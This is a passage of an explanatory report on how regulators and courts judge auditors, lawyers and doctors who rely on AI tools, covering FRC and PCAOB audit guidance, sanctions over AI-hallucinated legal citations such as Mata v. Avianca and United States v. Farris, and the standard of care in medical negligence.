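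The FRC also accepts that a firm may tolerate more errors from an AI tool if the audit as a whole becomes more reliable. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 contracts contain an accounting error, and an auditor reads 25 contracts chosen at random. The auditor has about a 22% chance of reading at least one of the ten. Now suppose a tool chooses the 25, with a 60% chance of picking each faulty contract. It will miss 40% of the faulty contracts on average, but it has a more than 99.9% chance of finding at least one.

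This comparison overstates the tool's advantage because auditors often choose contracts by risk already, so they would do better than 22%. The calculation also assumes that the tool's misses are independent. If all ten contracts share wording that the tool doesn't recognise, it may miss all ten.

ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) reports that Daniel Clark, who chairs the accountancy body's technology board, was disappointed by how little the guidance contains on automation bias. The FRC mentions the bias several times and recommends training to avoid it, but doesn't describe any methods that work. Training did not prevent automation bias in the experiments on doctors, so a firm that relies heavily on human review should test how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

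### Testing a tool that the firm cannot inspect

To certify an AI tool, an audit firm usually evaluates what goes into it, examines how it works and tests what comes out. The first two steps are often impossible when the tool is a language model the firm has bought.

The FRC says that a firm usually can't obtain the data on which the vendor trained the model. Detailed information about how bought components work inside may also be unavailable, although the firm may be able to get assurance from a third party. The FRC doesn't forbid the use of such components, but it says that the firm may need to change the amount and kind of testing it does, and that testing may matter more than it does for other tools.

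That is a sensible response, since a firm can measure a model's errors without understanding their cause. But testing can't fully replace inspection. Someone who reads the code of a program that adds up invoices can see that it will work on invoices nobody has tried, whereas a test of a language model is direct evidence only about cases like those tested. The FRC therefore suggests that tests include unusual and varied cases as well as ordinary ones, and cases aimed at the model's known weaknesses.

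It doesn't specify how many cases to test or what error rate is acceptable. Both depend on how auditors will use the output and how closely they will check it. A large firm at least has the resources to run a proper test. If its central team runs 3,000 varied cases without an error, the firm has evidence that an individual auditor could not gather. A firm that finds errors can still certify the tool, but should tell auditors what kinds to expect.

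The FRC's reasons to certify a tool again include an update that materially changes its performance, a materially different use, problems that users have noticed, a change in the standards and the passage of time. A firm can also release a tool to a few teams first. These teams often carry out the ordinary procedure in full alongside the AI one, so the firm can compare the two directly.

### Summarising board minutes

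Auditors often read the minutes of a company's board meetings to learn about risks, such as a lawsuit or a dispute with a lender. In one of the FRC's two worked examples, an imaginary firm builds a tool to summarise the minutes.

The tool divides the minutes into numbered passages. It summarises each meeting separately, then looks for themes across all the meetings, such as a problem that grows slowly over the year, and combines the results. The firm's specialists write the instructions, which tell the model to cite a numbered passage for everything it includes and to include any matter whose relevance is unclear.

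The central team tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and industries, and improves the instructions when it finds errors. The team doesn't require perfect results. Auditors learn which errors the tests revealed and that the tool sounds confident even when it is wrong.

The firm still requires the auditor to read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. The auditor must also look more closely at the cited passages if the summary conflicts with what they know about the company or affects their assessment of its risks.

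The imaginary firm considered building a more complex system, good enough that nobody would need to read the minutes. It decided against this because it was too unsure whether current models could work that well consistently, and because having the auditor read the minutes was more efficient. If auditors didn't read them, the firm would also have had to allow fewer errors when certifying the system.

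An auditor who reads all the minutes anyway may save little time, but the summary may direct attention to the right passages or reveal a pattern across twelve meetings that a tired reader would miss. The FRC doesn't say whether to read the minutes or the summary first, though starting with the minutes seems safer.

### When nobody checks each answer

In the FRC's second example, the AI does more on its own. Auditors often test a company's revenue by examining a sample of its customer contracts. Here, the audit firm's tool reads every contract and looks for signs of risk, such as a refund clause or a payment that depends on a future event. It scores each contract, and the auditors examine those that score above a threshold.

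The auditors consider whether the overall result fits what they know about the company, but nobody reviews the score for each contract. The tool refers a question to the auditors when it has low confidence in how to treat a clause. Otherwise the firm relies on its tests of the tool. The FRC considers these tests a good guide to how the tool will perform in use, because by default no human corrects individual scores in testing or in use.

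This works only if the client's contracts resemble the ones in the test. The firm therefore sets conditions for using the tool, and its auditors must check that the client meets them. The auditors must also watch for signs that the unselected contracts are riskier than expected, but careful work on the selected contracts may reveal little about the rest.

The firm could use litigators' method for testing document software and have an auditor read a random sample of the low-scoring contracts. A sample of 60 with no risky contracts would be a useful check for a serious failure of the tool, but up to about 5% of the low-scoring contracts could still be risky.

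The two examples differ because the auditor can read a year of board minutes in an afternoon but can't read thousands of contracts. If the company has only 30 contracts, the auditor should probably just read them.

### Small firms that buy their tools

The six firms in the FRC's review mostly preferred to build their own tools or get them from their international networks. Smaller firms are more likely to buy from vendors and seldom have a central team, so the same few people may have to choose, test and use a tool.

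The rules are the same for them. In *AI in audit*, the FRC accepts that a firm may be unable to get a tool's full development history from a vendor. It still expects the firm to document:

- how using the tool meets auditing and ethical standards
- how the firm made sure that the use of data to train or test it was lawful
- which versions the vendor supports
- whether, how and when the vendor will update it

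If the vendor updates the tool continuously without version numbers, the firm should document how it ensures the tool remains suitable. The firm may rely on independent assurance that the tool works as intended, but should check that the assurance covers accuracy and not just security.

Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and technology, said the 2026 guidance isn't detailed enough for small firms, which rely heavily on vendors for both technology and audit methods. Clark pointed out that most AI tools now used in audits are features added to existing products, and wanted more advice on what to ask vendors. An auditor's existing software may start writing summaries without anyone at the firm having decided to buy an AI tool.

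A small firm can reduce the problem by choosing uses where it can check all of the tool's output. The FRC gives the example of a language model that researches a company's business environment. If the auditors check all of the model's output against the cited sources, they may need to document less about the tool, because their conclusions no longer depend on it. A small firm can't check every score a tool gives to 400,000 journal entries, so it would need much stronger evidence from the vendor or from its own trial before relying on one. Past audits are a good source of test cases for that trial, if the client and the law allow the firm to use the data.

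### The American rules

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the audits of companies listed in the United States. It has rules on "technology-assisted analysis", the use of software to analyse electronic information. The PCAOB says the rules apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so for many companies the first audit covered is for 2026.

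These rules have three main effects on auditors who use AI to analyse a ledger. The board explained in *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) that it did not write them specifically for AI or for how firms approve their tools.

First, the rules clarify that a "test of details" applies to items within an account, such as the date or amount of a transaction. Auditors must perform these tests for significant risks, including fraud. Using an AI tool to match every invoice to a delivery record and a payment could qualify. Using it only to compare total revenue with a forecast would be an analytical procedure, which isn't enough on its own for a significant risk.

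Second, auditors must follow up on what the software flags. Under the board's 2023 proposal, they would have to consider whether flagged items were misstatements, revealed weak controls or new risks, or contradicted the auditors' earlier assessment. Asking management could help, but auditors would need evidence to evaluate the answers. The board adopted these provisions with some changes. It had already found auditors breaking existing standards when evaluating flagged items and judging the reliability of information from the company.

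Third, auditors must consider whether the data are genuine. A company often gives its auditors electronic documents that it received from outsiders, such as customers' purchase orders. Auditors must understand where these documents came from and how the company handled them. They must also test either whether the company changed the documents or its controls over them. Without this work, an AI tool could read 10,000 purchase orders correctly and still produce a false result because someone at the company had edited them.

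Auditors found this third requirement hard to apply. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, argued in its *Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date* (2025) that the requirement wasn't clear enough, and asked the board to postpone it. The board issued a policy statement on the requirement that September.

A separate standard, QC 1000, covers a firm's system of quality control, including its technology. It takes effect on December 15, 2026. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved the final amendments in November without changing that date, according to *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation* (Prickett, 2026).

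Under one of the amendments the PCAOB (2026) announced, a firm that finds a deficiency in one audit will have to look for similar deficiencies in others only if the first one led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. A faulty AI tool that many teams share could easily meet that condition. The firm would then need to know which audits had used the tool, and in which version. The board also plans to focus its inspections more on quality control, which would mean more attention to how firms approve and monitor tools.

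### How an inspector or court would judge the auditor

The FRC's guidance doesn't cite any enforcement case whose outcome depended on an AI tool. In *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the regulator said it wasn't responding to identified deficiencies in audit quality. An auditor's reliance on an AI tool would therefore probably be judged by existing standards and by cases about other kinds of reliance.

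Suppose a company inflates its revenue by secretly promising customers, in side letters, that they can return goods. An AI tool scores the company's contracts, the auditors examine the high-scoring ones and find nothing wrong, and the partner signs a clean report. The fraud is discovered a year later.

An inspector would first look at whether the auditors had sufficient appropriate evidence, meaning enough evidence that was relevant and reliable. If the company never gave the auditors the side letters, the tool couldn't have found them, and the inspector would ask how the auditors had checked whether they had all the contracts. If the tool did read the letters and gave them low scores, the inspector would question the firm as well as the auditors, asking whether the central team had tested the tool on contracts with return rights and how much other evidence about revenue the auditors had.

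Professional scepticism means keeping a questioning mind and taking contrary evidence seriously. If an auditor noticed that customers had returned an unusual quantity of goods in January but still relied on the tool's low scores, that reliance would be hard to defend.

In 2017, KPMG paid more than $6.2 million to settle SEC charges over its audit of Miller Energy, an oil company that had overstated the value of its Alaskan assets by hundreds of millions of dollars. The company's finance chief had based the value on an engineering report on its reserves, even though the report did not measure fair value. The SEC also penalised the partner in charge of the audit. An AI tool's output can mislead in the same way if an auditor uses it to answer a question the tool wasn't designed for.

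The audit file must let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand what the team did and why. The FRC's guidance suggests that auditors who use an AI tool to gather evidence record what the tool does, its version, the data or instructions they gave it, and how they used the results. They should also save the output, because a language model may give a different answer if an inspector runs it again. Auditors who checked the output carefully but kept no record may be unable to prove that they did.

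In 2021 the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Canadian firm $350,000 after staff changed the clocks on their computers so that the audit software would record false dates for their work. The board treated this as a failure of the firm's quality control. A firm can therefore be liable for how its staff use software, even when the software works properly.

Under the UK's standards on quality management and on directing an audit, the firm and the partner remain fully responsible when a tool fails, however advanced or autonomous it is, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Navigating Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Regulators already sanction both firms and partners, though the following two cases were not about AI. In 2021 the FRC fined Grant Thornton about £2.3 million and one of its partners about £88,000 over audits of the company behind the café chain Patisserie Valerie. In the United States,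 the PCAOB fined the firm WithumSmith+Brown $2 million in 2024 for widespread failures of quality control.

Under the rules on human specialists, an auditor who uses a property valuer must consider whether the valuer is competent and objective, and whether the valuer's methods, assumptions and data make sense. The auditor remains solely responsible for the audit opinion. Certifying an AI tool is roughly equivalent to checking the valuer's competence. But an auditor can ask a valuer to explain and defend an assumption, whereas a language model's explanation may have little to do with how it produced its answer.

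Certification would probably help an individual partner most when only the central team could have found the defect. It would help much less if the auditors had uploaded incomplete data, used the tool on an unsuitable client or ignored a warning sign. Blaming the vendor wouldn't satisfy a regulator in any of these situations, though the firm might recover some money from the vendor if the software licence allows it.

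A court hearing a negligence claim would ask similar questions about competence, but the claimant would also have to prove that the auditor's failure caused a loss. An inspector, by contrast, can criticise an audit even if the accounts turn out to be right. In the UK, an auditor normally owes a duty of care to the company, not to everyone who buys its shares. The FRC's guidance isn't binding, and the FRC says it will assess firms only against the standards. A court might still treat the guidance as evidence of what a competent firm would do, so a firm that doesn't follow it should record why.

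### The Deloitte Australia refund

In October 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to a government department. The report contained references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. A university researcher noticed the errors. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used a generative AI model.

This was a consulting project, not an audit, although the report's title included the words "assurance review". It concerned a computer system for enforcing the conditions of welfare payments, and Deloitte gave no opinion on anyone's accounts. The case therefore shows that invented references can get through review at one of the world's largest accounting firms, but not how an audit regulator would treat similar errors.

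## How have courts judged lawyers who relied on AI?

Courts have judged lawyers mainly on whether they read the authorities they cited, and rarely on whether they chose a good tool. Judges have sanctioned lawyers who used ChatGPT and lawyers who used research products from established legal publishers. In one case, the lawyer was running his firm's trial of the software.

### The legal test

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to written filings in civil cases in US federal trial courts. A lawyer who signs a brief certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The test is objective, so a lawyer who sincerely believed an invented case was real still breaks the rule if a competent lawyer in the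 same position would have looked it up.

The words "under the circumstances" leave some room for excuses. When the drafters tightened the rule in 1983, they mentioned how much time the lawyer had and whether they depended on another lawyer's work. A lawyer could argue that a well-tested research tool deserves the same trust as a capable colleague, but in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) the Supreme Court described the signer's responsibility as personal and nondelegable. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) also explains that anyone can check whether a case exists by looking up its citation for free on CourtListener, a public database of court records, though the lawyer still has to read the case.

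The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, requires bad faith for Rule 11 sanctions when the judge, rather than the opposing party, raises the problem. A lawyer's honest mistake about what an AI tool does could affect the outcome there, because the mistake may be careless without being dishonest.

Appeals courts and state courts ask much the same question under other rules and their own inherent powers. Some have recently spelled out lawyers' duty to check their filings. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require that filings include a verification that the authorities exist and the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In June, New York's court system published a model rule, described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026), that requires lawyers who use AI to "independently ensure" that a filing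 contains no fabricated material. Each judge may decide whether to adopt it.

Lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI. On December 4, 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court referred a lawyer to its disciplinary counsel over two fictitious cases cited in a criminal appeal. She denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief and couldn't explain where the cases came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court didn't decide whether she had used AI, because the duty applied either way.

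English lawyers don't sign an equivalent of the Rule 11 certificate. They must not mislead the court, and their duties to it override their duties to the client. A court can make a lawyer pay the costs they wasted, refer them to their regulator or, in the worst cases, start contempt proceedings.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

The problem became famous in 2023, when two New York lawyers opposed an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim by citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two stood by them and filed copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith. He ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion, as Charlotin records in *AI Hallucination Cases*.

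Judge Castel wrote that there was "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, in a passage that Relativity quotes. Later judges have repeated the point but held lawyers to the same duty of inquiry whatever tool they use. In a Florida case that Conventus Law describes, Judge Leibowitz wrote that AI use is "not inherently suspect" but that lawyers "must always conduct a reasonable inquiry".

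Castel attached one of the fake opinions to his ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the fake opinion into their databases, with links to other fake cases, and took a few days to remove it. A lawyer who looked up the case in either database during those days could have been misled.

### *United States v. Farris*

The leading decision on a professional legal product came from the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in April 2026. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug charges and was appealing a sentencing increase for his leadership role. His court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload trial court documents to CoCounsel, the AI assistant in Westlaw, which wrote a first draft of the opening brief. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours and filed it. He did the same with the reply brief.

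According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Farris* (2026), the judges became suspicious of a brief because its file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that didn't appear in the sources cited for them. All the sources were real, so these were misgrounded citations. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a sentencing increase in an earlier case, *Washington*, when the court had upheld it. It cited another case, *Anthony*, in which the court had ruled for the defendant, but on a point about counting participants that had nothing to do with Farris's appeal.

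The lawyer told the court that he was "not familiar" with CoCounsel, which his office had acquired the previous August, and had never used it this way for an appeal. He admitted that he hadn't adequately reviewed the draft. The court gave several reasons for rejecting his explanation:

- Lawyers shouldn't use technology without knowing how it can produce errors, and this applies even to tools from "trusted legal technology providers". The judges cited the Stanford and Yale study of legal research tools.
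- Lawyers must verify both the citations and the propositions they present, whatever tool they use. Citing real cases didn't excuse the false quotations.
- The lawyer had relied on unnamed staff to supervise the AI's work, when he or another lawyer should have done it.

The court removed the lawyer from the case and refused to pay him for the appeal. It sent its opinion to the Kentucky bar, and to the chief judge to consider discipline. It did not fine him, and it acknowledged that he had been candid and had no earlier finding of this kind against him. His client, Farris, had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

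*Farris* comes closer than most decisions to requiring lawyers to know about the AI tool they use. But knowing more about CoCounsel would have helped the lawyer only if it had led him to read *Washington* and *Anthony*, the cases his brief misstated. If he had read those cases, he would have caught the misstatements even if he had known nothing about the tool.

### Other lawyers who used legal products

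In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance case in California, two law firms represented the plaintiff. A lawyer at one firm prepared an outline with CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini. He sent it to the other firm, whose lawyers incorporated it into a brief without knowing he had used AI. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cases didn't exist.

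Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute, wrote that the authorities had persuaded or at least intrigued him until he looked them up. When he asked about two of them, the firms filed a corrected brief that still contained other AI errors. He struck the briefs and ordered the firms to pay $31,100, but declined to sanction the individual lawyers further, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. He called the episode "a collective debacle". The case is weak evidence that Westlaw's products invented anything, because the lawyer had used three tools, including a general chatbot.

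In 2024 a family court judge in Melbourne asked an Australian solicitor for the authorities supporting his client's position. He handed up a list of cases with summaries, generated by an AI feature of LEAP, practice-management software for lawyers. The judge and her staff couldn't find any of the cases. The solicitor hadn't verified the list, and told the court he hadn't fully understood how the tool worked. He apologised and paid the other side's wasted costs, but in *Re Dayal* the judge still referred him to the state regulator, partly because she thought it should know about such incidents as more lawyers adopted AI. A year later the regulator barred him from running his own practice or handling clients' money, and required him to work under supervision for two years.

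In August 2026 lawyers for State Farm, in a different case, admitted that eight of their filings cited seven nonexistent decisions. The lawyer responsible had used Irys, a platform built for legal work. She wrongly believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and ran its own citation check, Brinsa reports in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*. The lead lawyer apologised to the court and the plaintiff.

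In this case, reading the vendor's documents might have helped. Irys's current materials describe a case-law search that uses CourtListener, with citation checking as a separate function, and say that users need no Westlaw subscription. Brinsa cautions that this doesn't show which features the lawyer had at the time. Still, a lawyer who believes software has checked the citations should at least find out whether it has and what the check covers.

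In most of these cases, someone assumed that the checking had happened elsewhere. The second firm in *Lacey* trusted the first, the Irys user trusted a feature, and the lawyer in *Farris* trusted his staff.

### Could a vendor's promise or a successful test excuse a lawyer?

Choosing a trustworthy tool hasn't protected lawyers who didn't read the cases they cited. Vendors would still like lawyers to pay more attention to that choice. LexisNexis's general counsel argued in *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using AI?* (Smyth, 2026) that the right question is which AI lawyers can trust in court. That is a sensible question for a firm choosing a product.

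One attorney was fined despite quoting LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" promise. In discussing *Farris*, LLRX quotes Casetext's old promise that CoCounsel "does not make up facts". The lawyer in that case didn't rely on the promise, but the court's remark about trusted providers suggests it wouldn't have helped him.

Published tests can count against a lawyer. In *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect*, a 2026 New York case, a senior lawyer whose junior had filed fictitious citations said that he believed the firm had recently acquired an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw, and that he didn't know how to use AI. According to NYSBA, the court pointed out that the Stanford and Yale study had already shown that legal research tools hallucinate. NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026) describes a July case in which a federal court in Tacoma also rejected ignorance of the technology as an excuse.

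*Leiske v. Kidd*, from Delaware's Court of Chancery, comes closest to testing the "I tried the tool first" defence. The lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm hadn't approved for general use. He used it to help draft and condense arguments, and assigned the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). The brief attributed invented quotations and legal propositions to real cases.

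In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the judge (Will, 2026) ordered the lawyers in July to explain themselves. In November she fined the lawyer who signed the brief $2,500 for failing to verify it, but chose not to penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

A pilot doesn't necessarily measure accuracy, so *Leiske* doesn't show how a judge would treat a lawyer who had tested 300 citations and found no errors. But lawyers who cited accuracy rates in their defence have done badly. One told a New York appeals court that 90% of the citations in his papers were accurate, and another told a federal court that only 14 of 60 cases were hallucinations. NYSBA reports that neither argument impressed the judges.

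The courts' position makes sense even for a very good tool. If 1% of its citations are wrong, independently of each other, about a quarter of briefs with 30 citations will contain at least one error. The firm's test would be a good reason to use the tool for research, but the judge needs all 30 citations to be right, and the lawyer can make sure of that by reading the cited sources.

Evidence of testing might still help a lawyer by showing that an error was careless instead of dishonest, which matters in courts that punish only bad faith and probably affects the penalty in other courts. It could also matter more for work that nobody can check line by line, such as the large set of contracts in the ABA's example. A lawyer who read a case and searched for later decisions overruling it would have a strong argument that the inquiry was reasonable, even if the database missed one.

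The sanctions cases also concern errors that are visible in a filing. If an AI tool omits the best case for the client, there is no false citation for a judge to find. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. Those failures may hurt a client more than an invented quotation would, but a judge is much less likely to notice them.

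### Honesty after the error

Several courts have said that a lawyer's response to the errors affected the sanction. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. She had named Casetext and vLex among her sources, but the court didn't determine what had produced the errors. In June the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It told lawyers who discover such an error to alert the court and their opponent immediately and "disclose its source", according to Vaquill's review of the orders.

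A correction that removes only the obvious signs of AI can make matters worse. In *Leiske*, the lawyer admitted within a day of his opponents' complaint that he had used AI, and he filed a corrected brief. It left out the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon family's dispute over a winery, the lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law they had cited those cases to support. The federal court called this a cover-up. The lawyers had to pay about $110,000 in fines and their opponents' legal fees.

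Penalties have risen as the risk has become better known. In April 2025 a New York magistrate judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that by December an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay a total of $59,500 to the lawyers who found their fake citations. The largest sums mostly reimburse opponents for their time, so their size depends on how much work the false citations caused.

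### Partners, juniors and local counsel

In a Kansas patent case, one lawyer added research from ChatGPT to a brief without telling the others who signed it. The judge held that everyone who signed had a "nondelegable duty" to make a reasonable inquiry into the law, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*. This included a junior lawyer whose superiors had told him not to conduct a substantive review of that part. The judge said his superiors had put him in an "untenable position" but still found that he should have inquired.

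Local counsel are in a similar position. A lawyer from another state usually needs a locally admitted lawyer to join the case, and the out-of-state team may send that person a finished brief hours before the deadline. Courts have treated these lawyers, and others who signed or supervised without using the AI themselves, quite differently:

| Case | Role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (Wyoming, 2025) | Two lawyers signed motions that apparently nobody had given them to review | $1,000 fine each |
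| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025–26) | Local counsel | 15% of about $95,000 in opponents' fees |
| *Cassata* (New York, 2026) | Supervised the junior who used AI | $1,000 fine |
| Federal magistrate judge's order (Delaware, November 2026) | Local counsel, who said he received the brief at the last minute | Breach of conduct rules, but no fine |

In the Delaware case the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two lawyers. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the local lawyer had taken responsibility for the errors despite receiving the brief late. Those two facts seem to have spared him the fine, but not the finding of misconduct. It would be risky to treat a late draft as a defence, because even ten minutes can be enough to notice that something is wrong. In *Wadsworth* the judge said the hallucinations were noticeable on the face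 of the motions, which lacked details that Westlaw and Lexis add automatically (LawFuel's *The Partner Who Signed the Brief*).

Firms also have to supervise their lawyers, and a policy alone may not be enough. In the Mississippi case *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a junior lawyer and two supervisors had all attended a course on AI ethics. After the first hallucinations came to light, their firm limited AI use to one approved product. The junior had nevertheless drafted at least ten filings that contained hallucinations, and admitted using the chatbot Grok without verifying its output. The judge disqualified all three lawyers from representing the plaintiff and ordered the firm to audit its work. If the firm had checked a few filings for false citations, it might have caught her much sooner.

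### *Ayinde* and the duties of firm leaders in England

England's leading decision is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, from June 2025, in which two senior High Court judges heard two cases together. In the first, a barrister at the start of her career had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim. She denied using AI, but the court didn't accept her explanation. In the second, a claim for about £90 million, 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The judges thought it extraordinary that the solicitor had depended on the client for the accuracy of legal research.

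The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt but decided against proceedings, partly because of her inexperience and questions about how others had trained and supervised her. It held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on research that someone else did with AI, must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' collection of judgments or a reputable publisher's database.

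The judges also told managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical steps to ensure that everyone providing legal services understands their duties when using AI. They warned that in future cases the court would ask whether these leaders had done so. Leaders could meet part of that responsibility by choosing tools carefully, but they would also need to train people and make sure that the checking happens.

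A search of published judgments found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 that involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between oil companies based an argument on a ruling that AI had invented.

Lawyers can also rely on AI without choosing a tool. In a case reported in November, a senior prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent, and two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search, according to a report reproduced in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). A firm that approves tools carefully would still need to tell its lawyers not to trust the summary at the top of a search page.

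### Who appears in the Charlotin database?

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps the main list of court decisions about hallucinated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the list had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. The cases come from many countries, and some involve people who represented themselves. Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

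Charlotin's database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated content, even if it imposed no sanction, and a few in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. In one Missouri case in the database, the court later accepted a technical audit suggesting that a person had made the errors. The database omits false citations that nobody noticed or that no court discussed in a decision Charlotin could find. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers write with AI, so the database can't show how often using AI leads to false citations.

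Other counts have similar limits. The barrister Matthew Lee has collected 100 British incidents, including suspected and disputed ones. He provisionally attributes 18% to lawyers or their firms and 64% to people without a lawyer (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases involving lawyers, from June 2023 to early October 2025. Of the 129 firms or government offices involved, half were solo practices, 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers, and only two were firms of more than 1,000. Pfefferkorn suggests that lawyers in small practices have less time and support. That is plausible, but small practices also dominate the American profession, so their 90% share doesn't show how much more likely their lawyers are to file false citations.

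Only 34 of the 114 cases identified a tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's AI tools in six and LexisNexis's in three. In October 2026, Vaquill counted 587 US entries in the database that involved lawyers, of which 117 named a tool. About 57 named ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. Specialised tools therefore don't prevent the problem, but these figures can't show which tool is safer, because nobody has counted how many filings lawyers prepared with each one.

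The number of new cases appears to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The latest figures will probably rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. He mostly credits better AI for the decline, and doesn't think hallucinations are a major problem given how few cases there are. Some of the decline could also reflect a shift from invented cases to subtler misstatements, which opponents and judges are less likely to catch.

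### Claims by clients and claims against vendors

Sanctions protect the court and sometimes repay the opponent, but they don't compensate the lawyer's own client. To be compensated, the client would have to sue for malpractice and prove that the lawyer's carelessness caused a loss, which usually means showing that the case would otherwise have gone better. Farris would find this hard if his new lawyer made the same arguments properly. In *Ibach v. Stewart*, Alabama's Supreme Court dismissed an appeal because of extensive hallucinations. A client in that position would have a clearer loss, but would still have to show that the appeal could have succeeded.

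A court hearing a malpractice claim might examine the tool more closely than judges do when they impose sanctions. Suppose an AI tool reviews 5,000 contracts and misses the one that ruins a deal. The lawyer couldn't reasonably have read all 5,000, so the dispute would be about whether a competent lawyer would have relied on the tool after testing it and sampling its results as much as this lawyer did. A firm's records of its own tests could be most valuable in such a case.

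A lawyer who wanted the vendor to pay could be hindered by the contract, in which software vendors commonly limit their liability and tell users to verify the output. The lawyer could argue that the vendor's marketing was misleading, but would usually have to show that relying on the marketing was reasonable. A sanctions order finding that any competent lawyer would have checked the citations would badly weaken that argument.

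In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" to consumers. The commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

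## How is a doctor's reliance on AI judged after a patient is harmed?

Courts ask what a competent doctor would have done with the same patient and the same AI tool, and they depend on medical experts for the answer. A doctor's mistake is harder to judge than a lawyer's failure to check a citation, which a judge can look up, because even a careful doctor can lose a patient. Very few courts have yet had to judge a doctor's reliance on AI.

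### What a patient has to prove

In the United States and England, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence must show it is more likely than not that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and harmed them as a result. Doctors clearly owe a duty to the patients they treat, so the dispute is usually about the standard of care or causation.

Many claims fail because the patient or family cannot prove that the doctor's carelessness caused the harm. Suppose a sepsis alert does not go off, a doctor sends the patient home and the patient dies. Even if the doctor was careless, the family must show that prompt treatment would probably have saved the patient. If the chance of survival with prompt treatment was only 40%, the claim would normally fail in England, though some American states allow damages for the lost chance.

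A doctor who follows a wrong output isn't automatically negligent. If a program recommends ten times the usual dose of a common drug, any competent doctor should notice, and blaming the program would be no defence. But if software marks a scan as clear when it shows a bleed so faint that most radiologists would have missed it, a radiologist who relied on the software has a good defence.

A doctor who ignores a correct output isn't automatically negligent either. The doctor may have known that most of the tool's alarms are false, or that its maker tested it only on adults when the patient was a child. A court should judge the decision on what the doctor knew or should have known at the time.

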